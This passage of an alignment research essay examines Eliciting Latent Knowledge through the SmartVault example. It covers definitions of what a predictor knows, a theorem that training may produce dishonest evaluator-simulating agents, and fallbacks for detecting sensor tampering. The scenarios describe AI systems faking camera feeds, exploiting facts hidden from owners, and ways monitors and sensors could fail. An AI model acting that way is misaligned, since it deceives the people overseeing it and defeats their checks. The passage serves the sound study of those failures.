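The SERI MATS participant objected that the criterion may credit a model with too much knowledge, since a model can lower its loss using rules of thumb. Suppose the picture often flickers before someone tampers with the camera, and the predictor has learned that nothing moves in the picture after a flicker. Its forecasts then vary with tampering and are more accurate as a result, but it seems odd to say that it knows about tampering. Requiring a robust correlation helps, but nobody has specified how robust it has to be.

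A predictor may also represent claims that it doesn't treat as true. To forecast a thief's movements, it might track whether the thief thinks the alarm is on. This feature lowers the loss and usually matches the alarm's real state, but a reporter that uses it to answer questions about the alarm will repeat the thief's mistakes.

### Behind a faked screen

The SERI MATS participant also thought the use criterion counts too little as knowledge. Once the predictor has worked out that a fake screen will cover the camera, nothing behind the screen affects the video or the loss. The predictor therefore knows nothing about what happens there by the use criterion, although ELK is supposed to uncover events that the camera doesn't show.

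This objection doesn't apply to the tampering, or to a theft that helps explain it, because the forecast depends on both. In the three-variable vault, only a thief ever fakes the feed, so a predictor that infers the faking from the theft has used the theft to make its forecast.

The objection does apply to later events that don't affect the video. Suppose the thief covers the camera and then tries to force the lock on the diamond's case. The video is the same whether or not the lock holds, so a predictor that only has to forecast the video doesn't need to compute which happens.

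Sometimes the hidden events could have affected the video but happen not to. Suppose that one fake screen in 1,000 falls down and reveals the pedestal. A predictor that has kept track of the diamond can then predict what the camera will show, while one that hasn't may have to split its probability equally between two pictures, which adds one bit to its loss. Keeping track of the diamond therefore lowers the loss by an average of 0.001 bits per video with a fake screen, which might be enough for training to favour it. The predictor would then have a feature that follows the diamond and lowers the average loss, but makes almost no difference to the loss on any video where the screen stays up. It is unclear whether such a video meets ARC's one-sentence criterion. The longer list doesn't settle the question either, because none of its conditions is necessary.

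The owner may only need to know about the tampering. If they learn from the reporter that the camera no longer shows the room, they can reject the plan without knowing whether the lock will hold. It would be more dangerous if the predictor had learned to forecast a diamond after certain actions without representing a screen, as in the analogy with the Fermat test.

### An impossibility theorem that ignores computation

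*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty using an agent's own model of the world. The model is a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayesian network with additional nodes for the agent's decisions and for the score that training rewards. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value under the agent's model, given what the agent observes, and truthful if it gives the actual value. For example, a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

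Their main theorem is about *robustly capable* agents, which choose the best policy for every relevant set of circumstances. It makes these assumptions:

- Training rewards an answer when it matches an evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training cases but would make some elsewhere.
- The training method has no preference among agents that are robustly capable in the training cases.

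Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. This is ARC's human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

Even if an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set, training may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's labels instead of reporting whether the code is correct. The two give different answers only when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest.

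The main theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It establishes only that training may produce a dishonest agent. It doesn't apply to methods that examine an agent's internal workings, or to methods that favour some agents with perfect scores over others, as ARC's penalty for slow reporters does. Much of the result follows directly from the assumption that the method treats all such agents alike.

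Friedl and colleagues set computational limits aside. In a footnote, they acknowledge that one agent might make better use of a model than another because it has more computing power, but they assume that all agents "make optimal use of their world models". If an agent's model includes the rules of arithmetic and it observes a 2,048-bit number, it is therefore "in a position to know" the prime factors, because the number has only one prime factorization. When someone asks for a digit of the smaller factor, the only honest answer by this standard is the correct digit, so Maria would be dishonest if she guessed and got it wrong.

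They also write that even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest. But without the assumption of optimal use, honesty can be infeasible. In the earlier formula network with extra coins, for example, even choosing the more probable value of z is NP-hard.

The theorem and the hardness of inference are thus separate obstacles. Training could produce the evaluation simulator even if every agent had unlimited computing power, and guaranteeing that training produces the honest agent could still leave some answers infeasible to compute. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, which removes the problem of translating between the agent's variables and the developers'.

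The definitions give different verdicts on facts about the SmartVault:

| Does the predictor know the fact? | The feed is fake, and the forecast depends on this | The lock held behind the screen; the predictor worked this out but did not use it | What an encrypted page of English says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L-knowledge, with a separate limit on running time | Yes, if a short program can extract it | Yes, if a short program can extract it | No |
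| Use criterion, in one sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Best guess with optimal use of the model (Friedl and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Exploiting a fact and ignoring it

Demski distinguishes two ways hidden knowledge could lead to harm. In *malign use*, the system exploits a fact that people don't know. For example, the vault's AI might secretly eject itself and the diamond into space, leaving the sensors and the outside of the building looking normal but the inside empty. In *malign negligence*, the system understands that something harmful is happening but does nothing. For example, a burglar might fool the sensors and take the diamond, and the AI might not intervene because the theft doesn't affect its reward.

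L-knowledge fits negligence well because a negligent system ignores important information that it could have taken into account, and L-knowledge gives "could have" a definite meaning. If a short, fast program can extract the information, a close version of the system could have acted on it. Otherwise, that version would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find.

Demski worries more about malign use. He informally defines *planning-knowledge* of X as the ability to make plans that rely on X in an important way. A system with this knowledge would act differently if X were different, but still achieve similar ends. Demski conjectures that planning-knowledge of a fact implies L-knowledge of it, for some fairly low L. If the conjecture is right, a reporter that reveals L-knowledge would protect the owner from malign use, because a system could not exploit facts that are infeasible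 to extract from it.

The conjecture is plausible in simple cases. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two monitors at a time, and the AI always tampers with the camera feeding the other monitor. A program can then infer which monitor the guard is watching from the AI's choice of camera, using little more computation than running the planner.

The informal definition needs to be more precise, though. Suppose the AI receives an encrypted message that states which alarm is off. The AI can't read the message but forwards it to a robot that has the key, and the robot takes the safe route to the diamond. If a different alarm were off, the AI would forward a different message and the robot would still succeed. The AI's plan therefore relies on a fact that nobody could feasibly extract from its internal state. The owner could examine the robot instead, or forbid the AI to forward messages it can't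 read, but a proof of the conjecture would still have to account for this kind of delegation.

Related theoretical work offers some support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses an agent's behaviour to recover an approximate model of how its environment works. The model becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. The agent's choices can reveal probabilities. For example, suppose an agent has to bet on whether a door will jam at most r times in 100 attempts or more than r times. If a good agent switches its bet when r is about 30, the door jams about 30% of the time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. For this result, the agent only needs to be good at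 goals with two subgoals.

These theorems show that we can recover the rules by which the world changes. Demski's conjecture requires more because it concerns facts about a particular situation. Like the tables of a Bayesian network, the rules are enough to simulate the world, but using them to infer what caused a particular video may still be intractable.

### Harm without knowledge

A system might also do harm without knowing it. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center about the Fermat test, imagined an AI that tampers with sensors even though its predictor can't distinguish tampering from success. We could say that ELK has not failed here, because the AI doesn't know what it is doing. But the AI would still take "creative and competent actions that disempower humanity", and Christiano thinks we should try to prevent this whether or not we call it a failure of ELK.

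Christiano might accept an AI's ignorance as an excuse if knowledge were clearly defined. If an AI started a nuclear war in the same way an equally competent person would have, that would then not be a failure of alignment. But while the concept of knowledge is vague, people could explain away any failure by deciding that the system didn't know.

If tampering were impossible to recognise efficiently, many current approaches would fail. ELK methods try to reward honest answers, but training cannot produce a model that recognises tampering if there is no efficient way to do so. Examining the predictor's internals would not help, for the same reason. *Debate*, in which AI systems argue for and against a plan in front of a human judge, would also fail if the best plans depended on such a predictor. Christiano notes that a failure of debate might only make the system less competitive and not lead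 to tampering, though a large enough loss of competitiveness could itself be catastrophic unless developers coordinated.

In its work on anomaly detection, ARC has tried to avoid relying on the word "know" by asking instead whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail this test, because swapping the diamond is a far larger disturbance than those its atoms normally withstand. But the test still requires an efficient way to distinguish the normal reason from others.

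### What to do if tampering is hard to recognise

Christiano's first fallback for this situation is to make the sensors harder to fool, so that tampering takes more effort than protecting the diamond. The owner could install many redundant sensors and have people and other AI systems look for ways to defeat them. The sensors would only need to provide enough evidence to judge whether tampering was possible, not prove that it had occurred, and the owner could reject any plan that looked suspicious. Similarly, it is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving any trace.

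However, if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI that takes over the data centre can rewrite it. Christiano also still finds it frightening to rely on sensors to restrain the most capable AI systems. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives counterexamples to proposals based on the related hopes that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering, and that hidden tampering would resemble tampering people can see. It accepts that these hopes may hold in practice.

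Another fallback is to make accidental tampering so unlikely that only a system trying to tamper will succeed. Suppose one sensible-looking plan in a trillion would fool the sensors. A planner that searches a billion such plans without aiming to tamper has a 0.1% chance of finding one. If it regularly finds them, something in the planner must be steering towards tampering, and we might be able to detect that steering even if the predictor can't distinguish tampering from success. This is close to Demski's conjecture about planning.

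Christiano sees no proof that this method of detecting deliberate tampering would work, because the planner might also find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed. But the Fermat test isn't easy to turn into an example of such a planner, which suggests that detecting deliberate tampering may be a different problem. A planner could also build another agent to do the tampering, but that agent would have to tamper deliberately, so the same method might detect it.

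The last fallback is to check that the AI understands its situation well enough to know whether it is tampering. This requires a definition of knowledge under which dangerous systems count as knowing what they do, and a method that detects any tampering they know about. Christiano calls the idea a vague catch-all but thinks it deserves attention because it would be very strange for an AI to tamper without knowing it.

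One version would measure how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening in the world. If a reporter that used to need 0.1% of the predictor's computation began to need 10%, the owner would have some warning that answers were becoming harder to extract. But people can measure this only for questions whose answers they can check, and the computation needed for those answers may not indicate how hard it is to recognise tampering that nobody has been able to identify.
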